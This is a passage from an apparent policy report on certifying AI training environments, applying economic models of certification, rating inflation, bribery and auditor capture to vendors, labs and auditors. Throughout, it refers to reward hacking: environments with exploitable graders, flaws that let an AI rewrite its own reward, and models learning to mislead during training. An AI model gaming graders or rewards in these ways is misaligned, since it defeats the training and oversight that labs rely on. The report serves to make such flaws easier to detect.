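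If a certifier passes every environment worth more than 0, labs will pay 0.5 for any that pass, because that is their average value. The certifier can set its fee just below 0.5, and every vendor who would pass still gains slightly by paying it. A vendor gains nothing by skipping the test. Labs know that anyone who could pass would have taken it, so they assume an untested environment belongs to the half worth less than 0 and offer nothing for it.

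Half of all vendors pay, so the certifier earns almost 0.25 per environment on the market. Half of the environments are worth buying, and those have an average value of 0.5, so trade creates at most 0.25 per environment on the market. The certifier collects nearly all of that value through its fee.

Moving the pass mark away from 0 would lower the certifier's income. With the pass mark at t, a share (1 − t)/2 of environments pass and their average value is (1 + t)/2, so the certifier earns (1 − t²)/4, which is highest at t = 0. Publishing exact values would also earn the certifier less. Labs would pay each vendor the true value, so at a fee F only vendors with environments worth more than F would take the test. The certifier would earn F(1 − F)/2, which is at most 0.125, at F = 0.5, and environments worth between 0 and 0.5 would go unsold. The certifier earns twice as much with a pass mark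 at 0 because labs pay the same price for every environment that passes, so even vendors with weaker environments are willing to pay the high fee.

If every environment had some value, for example from 0 to 1, the certifier would have nothing to screen out, so it would reveal only that a vendor had paid for certification. *Informative Certification* (Celik and Strausz, 2026) derives this result again in a newer model. Labs would assume that an uncertified environment was the worst kind, so vendors who could have sold at the average price of 0.5 without a certifier would have to pay 0.5 for a certificate that gives no information about quality. The certifier would take the whole value of the trade without adding to it.

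The incentive to withhold results depends on the flat fee. *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification* (Pollrich and Strausz, 2023) shows that a certifier whose fee varies with the result can earn just as much while publishing everything. In the example, it would charge 0.9 to certify a value of 0.9 and 0.1 to certify a value of 0.1, and again collect 0.25 on average. But such fees would also reward the certifier for inflating results.

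### Competition between certifiers

Suppose a second certifier publishes exact values, and competition has pushed both fees close to zero. A vendor whose environment is worth 0.9 gets 0.5 with the pass mark and 0.9 with an exact certificate, so it switches, as does every other vendor whose environment is worth more than 0.5. The environments that still have a pass mark are worth 0.25 on average, so labs cut the price to 0.25, and every vendor above that switches too. The price halves at each step until the pass mark is worth nothing and labs know the value of every certified environment. Lizzeri's paper also concludes that competition can bring full disclosure.

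The process stops early if exact certificates cost more than a pass mark. If they cost 0.1 more, vendors below 0.2 keep the pass mark. The price difference should be small for environments, since an auditor who has already attacked every task can print the results for almost nothing. A bigger obstacle is that the first company to certify environments would have no competitors.

### When vendors decide how good to be

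In Lizzeri's model, quality is fixed before the certifier arrives. *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001) lets the seller choose it. Without a certifier, buyers can't see quality and won't pay for it, so the seller makes the cheapest product. A certifier raises quality, but not to the level the seller would choose if buyers could see quality themselves.

Suppose a vendor with efficiency t spends q²/(2t) to build an environment of quality q, and labs value that environment at q. If labs could see quality, the vendor would choose q = t, where one more unit of quality costs as much as it earns. Because the certifier doesn't know t, it does best with a fee that rises with measured quality. A high flat fee would drive away inefficient vendors, while a low one would let efficient vendors keep most of the gain.

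McClure (2015), in lecture slides on *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, gives the general condition for this policy. If t is spread evenly between 1 and 2, the condition becomes

1 − q/t = (2 − t)q/t²

The left side is the net gain from slightly higher quality. The right side is the extra profit that the certifier would have to leave to more efficient vendors to keep them from posing as this one and paying its lower fee. The solution is q = t²/2, so the least efficient vendor builds a quality of 0.5 instead of 1, while the most efficient still builds the full 2. Average quality is 22% below the full-information level.

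If a certifier reports only whether an environment passes, and the pass mark is at most 5% hackable tasks, a vendor at 6% has a strong reason to improve, but one at 5% gains nothing by getting down to 1%. Even so, *Optimal Quality Certification* (Zapechelnyuk, 2020) finds that pass-fail rules are among the best ways to motivate producers under standard assumptions. But the certifier has to know where to set the pass mark.

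### Hidden rejections

Many certifiers don't reveal who failed. *Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2008) describes how issuers of securities could historically keep an unwelcome rating unpublished by paying the rating agency a "break-up fee" for its work. In the paper's model, sellers don't know their own quality and can try a strict certifier first. If it secretly rejects them, they go to a lenient one.

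For example, suppose half of all tasks are good and worth $2,000, and half are ordinary and worth $1,000. The strict certifier passes only good tasks, and the lenient one passes both. Trying a second certifier takes time, which costs the vendor a tenth of the price.

If every vendor went straight to the lenient certifier, labs would pay $1,500 for its certificate. But a single vendor could do better by trying the strict certifier first. It would get $2,000 half the time and $1,350 otherwise, or $1,675 on average. Every vendor has the same incentive, so labs come to see the lenient certificate as a sign of an earlier rejection and pay only $1,000 for it. Vendors then get either $2,000 or $900, an average of $1,450, which is less than the $1,500 each would have received if none had tried the strict certifier.

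If certifiers had to publish rejections, a vendor who failed the strict test could no longer hide the failure. Trying that test first would bring in $1,450, while going straight to the lenient certifier would bring in $1,500, so vendors would skip the strict test. Labs would then know less than before, because good and ordinary tasks would carry the same certificate. The 2013 revision of *Fear of Rejection?* concludes that mandatory publication never hurts sellers as a group but can leave buyers less informed. A certifier that published the grade itself would avoid both the delay and the loss of information. If vendors could otherwise hide rejections, they would prefer this certifier as long as grading added less than $50 to the cost of each task.

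The case for publishing rejections is much stronger for environments. Farhi and colleagues assume that repeating a test always gives the same result, but repeated searches for exploits can give different results. Suppose half of all environments are flawed, sound ones always pass, and each test has an 80% chance of catching a flawed one, as in the earlier retesting example. Then 17% of certified environments are flawed if each vendor gets one attempt, and 40% if vendors can try up to five times in secret.

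### Why rough grades can inform more

*Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2014) considers a certifier that wants only to inform the public. Even this certifier may inform the public better with rough grades than with exact scores, because a seller of middling quality has little reason to go through certification for a published middling score. If the certifier reports only a pass, that seller gets the same grade as better sellers and is more willing to apply.

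In the simplest example, quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and applying costs the seller c. If the certifier publishes exact scores, a seller of quality x who applies nets x − c. If everyone above x applies, buyers value the rest at their average quality, x/2. A seller is indifferent when x − c = x/2, so only those above 2c apply. The table compares three rules by their error, the average squared gap between true quality and buyers' estimates. Without certificates, the error would be 0.083.

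| Disclosure rule | Sellers who apply, c = 0.1 | Error, c = 0.1 | Sellers who apply, c = 0.4 | Error, c = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact scores | 80% | 0.0007 | 20% | 0.043 |
| Pass mark at 0.5 | 50% | 0.021 | 50% | 0.021 |
| Pass mark, with exact scores for the best | 90% | 0.0002 | 60% | 0.011 |

Exact scores inform buyers better than a bare pass mark if c is below about 0.31. If task values range from $0 to $2,000, that threshold is about $630 per task. The audit priced earlier cost $188 per task, so the argument for a bare pass mark is weak for expensive tasks, unless vendors are very reluctant to hand over their code. If tasks are worth at most $200, a $188 audit would deter every vendor, whatever the certifier published.

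The argument also applies only if sellers can refuse certification. Harbaugh and Rasmusen found that only 5 of 174 voluntary environmental labels in rich countries gave exact or finely divided grades, while all 5 mandatory labels did. If the largest labs stopped buying untested environments, vendors would have to apply even if the certifier published exact scores.

### When testing reveals something new to the vendor

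*Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2024) models a situation closer to that of vendors who never hear how training went. Sellers learn their product's quality only from the test. They can hide the result, and buyers can't tell a hidden result from an untested product. An unsold product is worth more to its seller if it is good.

In one version of the example, a product's value to buyers is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the seller could get 80% of that value by keeping the product. An untested product is therefore worth 0.4 to its seller on average. A certifier that measures quality exactly does best by charging 0.18, at which 56% of sellers buy the test. The other sellers and those with bad results all sell without a certificate, for 0.4. The certifier could instead test everyone for a fee of 0.1, which would earn the same revenue but require almost twice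 as many tests.

Now suppose a regulator allows the certifier to report only whether quality is above 0.8. A product that fails is still worth 0.4 on average, so a bad result hurts the seller less. The certifier can charge at most 0.1, and at that fee every seller buys the test. The buyers' average squared error falls from 0.053 to 0.043, even though each certificate contains less information. Asseyer and Weksler suggest that real markets show the same pattern. Only about half of American municipal bonds carry a finely graded credit rating, while the much coarser Energy Star label covers 96% of the dishwasher market.

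This result probably matters most for exclusive sales, because a vendor who sells exclusively gives up all other sales of the environment, and those are worth more if the environment is good. Under an ordinary licence, the vendor gives up little because it can still sell the same environment to other labs.

Celik and Strausz assume that sellers know something about quality and that testing would reveal more. They find that a certifier without competitors reveals everything sellers already know but holds back new test data. It can reveal what sellers know without any testing, by offering the same empty certificate at a range of prices. Buyers see which price a seller chose and take a high price as a sign of the seller's confidence.

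In the paper's main example, perfect information would create a value of 1/2 per seller. The certifier earns the most, 1/3, by using only the price list and providing no test data. Test data would create more value, but confident sellers expect good results and so benefit most from an informative test. If the certifier offered such tests cheaply to less confident sellers, it would have to lower its other prices to keep confident sellers from choosing them too. The price list looks fragile, since every seller is indifferent between all the prices on it. But the incentive to withhold test data is worrying, because new test data is the main thing a certifier of environments has to offer.

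### Few buyers who can test for themselves

Lizzeri's certifier can take all the gains because buyers can't check an untested product, whereas labs can check environments themselves. In the earlier example of shared audits, an outside audit saved each lab $70 of checking per task. If the certifier charged a vendor much more than $70 per task for each buying lab, the vendor could skip the certificate and lower its price to cover the lab's extra checking. The cost of checking therefore limits the fee, unless the certifier finds faults that labs would miss.

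A small number of large buyers can also demand more detail. Farhi and colleagues argue that rejections stay hidden in a competitive market because sellers choose the certifier, regardless of who pays. They point to entrance exams, where colleges decide which tests count and applicants have historically had to show their failed attempts. A few labs could similarly agree to accept certificates only from certifiers that publish full results and list every failed audit.

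If a certifier publishes only a pass mark, a vendor that owns its test report can still show it to labs. Vendors with the best reports would do so first, and labs would then wonder whether the others' reports were worse. A certifier could prevent this by forbidding vendors to share their reports, so labs should check its vendor contract for such a clause before relying on its pass mark.

### Several kinds of quality, measured with error

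The models reduce quality to a single number, but an environment has at least a blind hackability rate, a white-box hackability rate and a rate of wrongly rejected answers, and labs will weigh them differently. Suppose one environment has exploits on 8% of its tasks and rejects correct answers on 1%, while another has the opposite rates. A lab that catches most cheating during training, as Xiaomi tries to do, might prefer the first, while a lab with weak monitoring should prefer the second. Both environments fail if the certifier allows at most 5% of either fault, and both pass if it allows 10% in total, so neither result helps a lab choose between them.

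Harbaugh and Rasmusen warn that their model does not suit products that should fail because of a single bad attribute, such as a hazardous chemical. Some environments have faults of this kind. For example, a realistic interface does not make up for a flaw that lets an AI rewrite its own reward.

Random error is most likely to change the result when an environment is close to the passing threshold. Suppose a certifier attacks 50 randomly chosen tasks from a large environment and passes it if no more than two have exploits. An environment with exploits on 8% of its tasks will pass 23% of the time, while one with exploits on only 3% will fail 19% of the time. A lab that sees only "passed", rather than "2 of 50", can't tell how imprecise the result is and may treat an environment that barely passed like one in which the certifier found no exploits.

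### A pass mark or a test report

| | Pass mark | Test report |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for vendors to improve | Strong just below the line, none above it | Some at every level |
| Use to labs with different needs | Limited to one set of priorities | Each lab can set its own limits |
| Uncertainty | Hidden | Visible in the counts |
| Middling vendors | More willing to apply | May stay away if testing is costly |
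| Work for the buyer | Almost none | Someone has to read and interpret it |
| Risk to the vendor | Reveals little about the product | May expose exploits and code |

A test report suits environments better than a pass mark, because labs employ people who can read a report and labs have enough buying power to insist on one. This weakens the main argument for a pass mark, which is that it saves buyers effort and persuades more sellers to apply. A pass mark is more useful for cheap tasks, which a lab may buy by the thousand without studying each one.

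The report should not be fully public, because a published exploit could end up in the training data for labs' next models. A certifier could publish the number of faults and every failed audit, and share the exploits only with the vendor and with labs that are buying the environment. A certifier without competitors has little reason to provide this much detail unless labs demand it, so labs should agree on the report's contents before the first certifier sets its own terms.

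## What happens when the seller pays the certifier

In Lizzeri's model, the certifier may publish very little but never lies. A real certifier might lie, especially if the vendors it judges pay it. Vendors are the most likely to pay for certification, because a certificate raises the price of a good environment, while each lab would rather wait for a rival to pay for a shared audit. Bond ratings work the same way. The company or government that issues a bond pays an agency to rate it, and investors read the rating for free. Economists call this arrangement issuer-pays, and most of the evidence on how it affects raters' judgement comes from bonds.

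### Bribery, leniency and shopping

Economists call it capture when a certifier takes a bribe to pass a product it knows does not meet the standard. The bribe need not be cash. *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz, 2004) gives the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's false accounts and allegedly received lucrative side contracts in return. A certifier can also profit by skipping the work. In January 2002 the German government had to recall the meat of 26,000 cattle because a laboratory, mainly to cut costs, had carried out 40,000 unreliable tests for BSE (mad cow disease). The environment audit priced earlier in this report costs about $94,000, so a certifier that invented the results of ten such audits a year would save about $940,000.

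The certifier wants the seller's next order, so it settles doubtful cases in the seller's favour even if the two have no deal. Audits of environments leave plenty of room for this, since the choice of counting rule alone moved Rajan's hackability rate from 22.4% to 8.2%. A certifier that always picked the most lenient rule could cut sellers' reported rates by more than half without stating anything false.

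Rating shopping can mislead buyers even if every certifier is honest and strict. A vendor can order several audits, or ask several certifiers for a preliminary result, and show labs only the best result.

### When honesty pays

In Strausz's model, a new seller arrives in each period with a product of random quality. Before testing it, the certifier can offer to sell the seller a top certificate for a bribe. Buyers discover the true quality once they use the product, and they never again believe a certifier that has lied to them. The certifier therefore compares the bribe with all the profit it would lose later. It stays honest if

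δπ/(1 − δ) ≥ B

where π is its profit per period from honest work, B is what the largest bribe is worth to it, and δ is the discount factor, the value today of a dollar that arrives one period later.

Strausz assumes that buyers always find out. If they find out only with probability q, the expected loss shrinks in proportion, and the condition becomes

qδπ/(1 − δ) > B

Suppose a certifier makes $1 million in profit a year and has a discount factor of 0.9. Its future profit is then worth 0.9/0.1 × $1 million, or $9 million. A vendor offers it $500,000 for a false pass. With a 5% chance of exposure, the certifier's expected loss is $450,000, so it gains by accepting. With a 10% chance, the expected loss rises to $900,000 and it does better to refuse. The expected loss equals the bribe when the chance of exposure is about 5.6%.

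| Situation | Future profit at stake | Chance of exposure needed |
|---|---|---|
| As above | $9 million | 5.6% |
| Exposure comes three years later | $6.6 million | 7.6% |
| Discount factor of 0.7 | $2.3 million | 21% |
| Four certifiers share the market equally | $2.25 million | 22% |
| Another $4 million a year of other business is also at risk | $45 million | 1.1% |

The discount factor reflects the risk that the certifier's market will shrink or disappear, as well as interest. A certifier that sees a good chance of labs moving all their environment building in-house within a few years has less future business to protect, and in a market this young, 0.7 may be more realistic than 0.9.

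Certifiers have less reason to be honest when several split the market, because each has less business to lose while a bribe for one false pass stays the same size. Strausz concludes that honest certification is a natural monopoly, because one certifier with all the business can stay honest at lower fees than several can. This conflicts with Lizzeri's finding that competition can bring full disclosure. Labs that encourage certifiers to compete may get more detailed reports from certifiers with less incentive to be honest.

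High fees also help keep the certifier honest, up to a point. They add to its future profit and can reduce the largest bribe a seller would offer. A higher fee discourages some fairly good sellers from applying, which raises the average quality of uncertified products and so the price a seller can get without cheating. The effect on bribes is small, though. If testing is free and bribes reach the certifier in full, the profit-maximising fee sustains honesty at discount factors down to 0.857, and the best fee for sustaining honesty lowers that only to 0.854.

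The model also explains why a lab might believe a certifier when it wouldn't believe the vendor. Each vendor risks only its own future sales, whereas a certifier that takes a single bribe risks its income from all vendors. If ten vendors take turns selling, one per period, a vendor's own word is credible only if the discount factor is at least 0.960.

Detailed certificates make bribery more tempting. *Informational opacity and honest certification* (Pollrich and Wagner, 2013) extends Strausz's model to certifiers that deliberately add noise to their results. Suppose half of all tasks are good and worth $2,000, and the rest are worthless. If the certificate always distinguishes them, the vendor of a worthless task would pay up to $2,000 for a false one. If the certifier randomly gives a quarter of the good tasks the lower grade, a task with that grade is worth $400 on average, because one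 in five is good. The largest bribe a vendor would pay then falls to $1,600. Few vendors of good environments would accept this lottery, so the result is more useful as a warning that detailed test reports, though more informative than a pass mark, need better protection against bribery.

### Why a false pass may stay hidden

The buyers in Strausz's model learn the truth by using the product, but labs often won't. A false certificate damages the certifier only if several things happen. Training has to trigger the flaw. Someone has to notice the cheating, trace it to one environment out of perhaps a hundred, and conclude that the certifier was dishonest rather than unlucky. Then other labs have to hear about it. With invented but fairly generous probabilities of 90%, 50%, 50%, 40% and 50% for these steps, the chance of exposure is 4.5%, too low to outweigh the $500,000.

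Tracing the damage is probably the hardest step. When a model has trained on many environments, it is hard to tell which one taught it a habit, and Anthropic found no single root cause when it searched its training for the source of one such habit. Faults that teach a model to mislead, rather than to exploit one particular grader, may become apparent only after release, when the lab has already used the environment in several runs.

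A certificate that holds only for a stated attacker and budget also gives a dishonest certifier an excuse. If a lab finds an exploit, the certifier can reply, sometimes truthfully, that the exploit was too rare to turn up in 10,000 attempts.

Feedback on the accuracy of bond ratings is also slow and imprecise because, as Becker and Milbourn (2011) point out in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, defaults are infrequent and can lie far in the future. Where false passes are hard to detect, few cases of capture would be documented even if capture were common. This weakens Strausz's inference that certifiers usually resist capture, which he bases on documented cases being fairly rare.

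### Clients worth keeping

The wish to keep a client can tempt a certifier more than a bribe. Suppose a vendor accounts for a share s of a certifier's profit and will leave for good if its environment fails. If the certifier fails the environment, it loses a share s of its future profit, whereas if it wrongly passes the environment, it has a probability q of being exposed and losing all its future profit. Failing the environment is therefore more profitable only if q is greater than s. For a client that brings in 20% of the profit, the chance of exposure has to exceed 20%, even if no one has offered a bribe. In the example above, keeping this client is worth $1.8 million, more than three times the bribe.

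Four American companies hold over 75% of the environment market. If they bought certificates in proportion to their market share, each would provide about 19% of a certifier's income on average. A vendor's threat to leave its certifier is weaker if labs accept only one certifier, because the vendor can't switch to another that labs would accept.

The market for structured products, which are bonds backed by bundles of mortgages or other loans, was also concentrated. In *The Credit Ratings Game*, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010) cite an American regulator's sample of deals backed by subprime mortgages (loans to risky borrowers), in which 12 arrangers accounted for 80% of the business. In their model, a rating agency receives an imperfect signal of whether an investment is good or bad and proposes a rating. The issuer pays only if it wants the rating published. The agency loses reputation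 if it gives a good rating to an investment that later defaults. Some investors see through inflated ratings, while others take them at face value.

A credit rating agency inflates its ratings more when more investors trust them and when defaults are less likely to expose the inflation. Both conditions hold in a boom. The agency also gives more generous ratings to large or repeat issuers. More precise testing has no clear effect on inflation, because it makes a good rating more valuable to sell but also makes a false one easier to detect. Better auditing methods therefore would not necessarily make an environment certifier more honest.

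In the model in *Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009), reputation disciplines a rating agency only if enough of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. If complex products become a major source of income, the agency is sometimes too lax, and it always inflates ratings once its reputation is good enough. It can then go through cycles, building trust with accurate ratings and later exploiting it with inflated ones.

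This is a problem for a start-up that certifies only environments. An established testing company with other customers has more to lose, as the last row of the table above shows, but only if those customers would care. A manufacturer that needs its smartcards tested might not leave a laboratory over a dispute about graders.

### Choosing the kindest honest certifier

In a model by Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), rating agencies report their findings truthfully, but ratings still mislead some investors. Bolton and colleagues summarise the model as showing that noisier information gives issuers more opportunity to shop for favourable ratings and take advantage of naive buyers.

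Sampling noise can affect the result even when every certifier counts exploits correctly. The earlier environment, for example, has exploits on 8% of its tasks but would pass if a random sample had exploits on no more than 4%.

| Tasks in each sample | One certifier passes it | At least one of three passes it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 23% | 54% |
| 200 | 1.8% | 5.4% |

If certifiers use small samples, a vendor who can hide bad results will probably get a pass from at least one of three. Trying several certifiers seldom works when they use samples of 200. But larger samples don't help if certifiers count exploits by different rules, because the vendor can choose the one with the most lenient rule.

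A lab that knows how many audits a vendor ordered can allow for results the vendor didn't show, but a lab that takes one clean certificate at face value will overpay. In Bolton and colleagues' model of credit ratings, this kind of trust can make two rating agencies worse than one. Investors could learn more from two ratings than from one, but the issuer also gets two chances at a good rating, and the second effect is larger over a broad range of conditions.

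How buyers combine several ratings also matters. Until July 2005, a widely used Lehman Brothers bond index took the lower of a bond's ratings from the two largest agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), so a bond that one rated investment grade and the other rated junk counted as junk. Lehman then added a third agency, Fitch, and used the middle of the three ratings, so a favourable rating from Fitch could lift a disputed bond out of junk. Labs will face the same choice if several certifiers audit one environment. If they take the worst result, a vendor gains nothing by shopping for a lenient certifier, as long as it cannot hide audits.

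### What happened to bond ratings

In July 1974, S&P switched from charging investors to charging bond issuers, four years after Moody's had done the same. This is the closest thing to an experiment on who pays. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. When only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P made the switch, S&P's ratings rose and the gap disappeared. Because both agencies rated the same bonds, a general improvement in credit quality can't explain the change.

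Jiang and colleagues studied bonds issued from 1971 to 1978 and found that S&P's ratings rose by about 20% of a rating category on average. The rise lowered the interest rate on a bond by about 0.1 percentage points, which saved the issuer $51,000 a year, or over $222,000 in 2010 dollars. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating, which suggests that the conflict of interest caused the rise.

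*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) gives a more favourable explanation of the same period. It accepts that ratings became more optimistic but finds that the optimism was informative. Companies with the more optimistic ratings went on to earn higher profits, and agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely at predicting default, compared with agencies paid by investors. The suggested reason is that an issuer under contract with an agency shares more private information with it.

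The two findings are compatible, because an agency can raise its clients' ratings a little and, with better information, still get better at telling strong borrowers from weak ones. For environments, the benefit of better information could be large. A vendor that orders its own audit can give the auditor the grader's code, which makes exploits far easier to find and which a buyer's auditor may never see. A slightly lenient auditor with the code might therefore tell labs more than a strict one without it.

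The evidence on competition is more disputed. Becker and Milbourn studied its effects using the growth of Fitch, whose share of bond ratings in the median industry rose from under a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, so they could compare changes in the two older agencies' ratings between industries where competition increased more and those where it increased less.

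Where Fitch's share was higher, ratings by S&P and Moody's were higher too, and they explained less of the variation in bond yields. They also predicted default less well. In one of the paper's analyses, when Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated as junk were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade. When Fitch's share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

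Becker and Milbourn tested several other explanations. Financial ratios from companies' accounts predicted default no worse where Fitch had a large market share, so Fitch had not just grown in industries where default was harder to foresee. The results also held when the researchers replaced Fitch's actual share with a forecast based only on its 1995 share. Ordinary shopping for ratings is an unlikely cause, because S&P and Moody's rated more than 99.95% of the bonds that Fitch rated. The decline fits Strausz's theory better, since the older agencies had less future profit to protect and therefore less reason to be accurate.

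A later study, *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015), used the same measure but controlled differently for unobserved differences between industries. It found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. The claim that competition inflates ratings is therefore unsettled, because it depends on a statistical choice that researchers disagree about.

Structured products provide the best-known failures. From 2007 onwards, agencies downgraded many securities that they had given top ratings during the boom. In April 2007 an analyst at one of the main agencies wrote in an email that an investment "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". Griffin and Tang compared agencies' final ratings of these products with the output of the agencies' own statistical models. Bolton and colleagues report that the agencies often adjusted the output before settling on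 a rating, and that the adjustments tended to raise it. Mathis and colleagues found that the share of subprime mortgage securities rated AAA, the top grade, rose over eight years, other things being equal.

The adjustments are the part of this record most relevant to environments, because an agency can run a sound model and still give an inflated rating if someone is allowed to change the result afterwards. A certifier's software might flag 40 possible exploits, and its reviewers might dismiss 30 as harmless. Some dismissals will be right, as they were in Rajan's study, but a buyer can't tell how many exploits were dismissed unless the certifier reports the number flagged as well as the final count.

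### Laboratories that vendors pay

Security evaluation is a closer parallel to environment audits than bond rating, because the evaluator attacks a product and reports whether the attack worked. Vendors of payment terminals and smartcards usually choose and pay the laboratory that evaluates their product. In 2008 researchers at Cambridge University examined two widely used payment terminals that had passed security evaluation. The researchers could read card details and PINs from both by tapping a poorly protected connection inside. Steven Murdoch, who took part in that work, later wrote about such failures with Mike Bond and Ross Anderson in *How Certification Systems Fail* (2012).

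The vendor's payment may not have caused these failures, since a careful laboratory with no conflict of interest can also miss an attack. But the incentives are poor, because the vendor wants a quick, cheap certificate while banks and shoppers bear the losses from fraud. The German BSE tests had the same problem. The cattle producers knew that the laboratory's procedures were sloppy, according to Strausz, but the people who ate the beef did not. A vendor of environments would also know if an audit had been superficial, and would have little reason to complain.

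### The case for letting vendors pay

Charging buyers instead of sellers also has drawbacks. *Certification in Concentrated Markets* (Stahl and Strausz, 2012) compares the two arrangements in a model where the certifier is always honest. When sellers pay, those with good products buy certification to signal their quality, and those with bad products don't. Buyers who pay use certification as an inspection, to catch sellers who ask too high a price.

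In the earlier example, half of all tasks are good. A good task is worth $2,000 and costs $1,200 to build, while a bad task is worth $200. A test costs $300. If vendors pay for the test, those with good tasks get them certified and sell them for $2,000, and the others sell uncertified tasks for $200. Labs then know the quality of every task, even though the certifier tests only 50 in every 100.

If labs pay for the tests, they have to decide which tasks to test. Suppose vendors of good tasks ask $1,600. Every vendor of a bad task would ask the same if labs never tested, but none would if labs always tested, and the tests would then be a waste of money. In equilibrium, labs test 87.5% of the tasks offered at $1,600, and 27% of vendors with bad tasks ask that price. Those vendors have a one in eight chance of not being tested, so they earn $200 on average, the same as they would by being honest.

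Labs now test about 56 tasks in every 100. They reject about 12 bad ones that they would have bought at $200, and still pay $1,600 each for one or two bad tasks they didn't test. Seller payment is better on all three counts, though not by much in this example. The rejections also depend on the assumption that the vendor can't lower its price after a test. In practice, a lab could make a lower offer.

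In the model, the certifier also earns more when sellers pay, so without intervention the market tends towards seller payment. Stahl and Strausz leave capture out of the model and present their result as a benchmark. They argue that moving to buyer payment has a drawback, so there should be a good reason for it. They add that buyers, too, can have an incentive to capture certifiers.

Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found signs of a conflict of interest at Egan-Jones, a rating agency paid by investors. The agency tended to upgrade bonds that offered higher yields. Capital rules use ratings to limit how much risk some investors can take, so an inflated rating lets those investors hold a risky, high-yielding bond as though it were safe.

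Labs currently have no such reason to want inflated certificates, because no regulator counts them. That would change if a law, an insurer or a large customer required labs to train models only on certified environments. Within a lab where individual teams buy their own environments, a researcher who wants to start training may also prefer a lenient certifier, even if the company would be better off with a strict one.

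### How closely labs resemble bond investors

Many bond investors had little reason to question a rating. Bolton and colleagues suggest that trusting investors may include pension fund managers, whose pay depends only slightly on how the assets perform. Rules also require some investors to hold only bonds with good ratings. A lab, by contrast, suffers directly if an environment is bad, employs people who can find exploits, and buys from the same vendors repeatedly. It can also repeat an audit, whereas an investor can't rerun a mortgage to see whether it defaults.

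Retesting can make exposure likely enough to be a useful deterrent, at a modest cost. Suppose labs retest one in ten certified environments, chosen at random, and a retest catches a false pass 80% of the time. The chance of exposure is then at least 8%, which is enough to deter the $500,000 bribe but not to stop a certifier from favouring a client worth 20% of its profit. To stop that, labs would have to retest more than a quarter of that client's certified environments.

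A retest can also show whether a wrong certificate was a lie or bad luck. Suppose a certificate reports no exploits in 10,000 blind attempts, and a lab repeats 500 of them with the same attacker and finds five. Even if the true rate were 3 in 10,000, the highest consistent with the certificate at 95% confidence, fewer than one in a million such retests would find five or more exploits. The certifier could not plausibly blame chance. It could still defend a doubtful ruling on whether a passing answer was an exploit, so retesting exposes invented results much better than it exposes leniency.

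This protection depends on labs telling each other what they find. If an environment has been sold exclusively to one of five equally important labs, only that lab can retest it. If the lab reports a false pass publicly, the certifier stands to lose $9 million, and an 8% chance of that loss has an expected cost of $720,000. If the lab stops trusting the certifier but doesn't tell the others, the loss is a fifth as large, and the expected cost of $144,000 is well below the bribe. Labs keep their training problems secret, so a lab is more likely to stay quiet than to publish, unless the labs have agreed to share such findings.

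Labs also buy certificates so they can check less. A lab that trusts a certifier more saves more on checking but catches fewer false passes, which makes it more like the trusting investors in Bolton and colleagues' model. The resemblance is probably closest for cheap tasks bought by the thousand, most of which nobody will look at again. A lab that pays $300,000 for a replica of Slack has a strong reason to check the audit. Vendor payment is therefore less dangerous for expensive environments, if the lab gets the files and results it needs to repeat the tests.

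## Rules that keep certifiers honest

One way to keep certifiers honest is to have the vendor pay for the audit without choosing the auditor or negotiating the fee. Other ways are to recheck a sample of certifiers' work, accredit them, make them legally liable, and have them owned by those who lose money when a certificate is wrong. The best evidence comes from factories in western India, where researchers changed several rules at once and measured the effect on auditors and pollution.

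### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the ordinary system, in which each plant chose and paid its own audit firm. Auditors visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the state regulator.

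The formal safeguards were strict. Audit teams had to renew their licence every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000. Many auditors can't have taken all the required measurements for what they were paid.

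The researchers worked with the regulator on an experiment covering all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly placed 233 plants under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 in the old system. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
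- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took surprise readings at some plants in the old system so the researchers could compare the two.

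| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Particle readings that auditors put just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings that the colleges found just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

"Just under" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. In the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for particle pollution, while the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but the table shows that some auditors still invented convenient numbers.

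In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems. These firms reported more pollution under the new system, so better auditors don't explain the improvement.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than plants under the old system, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the drop was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the old system. Capping the top 1% of readings shrinks it to 0.11 standard deviations, although the researchers argue that those readings are genuine.

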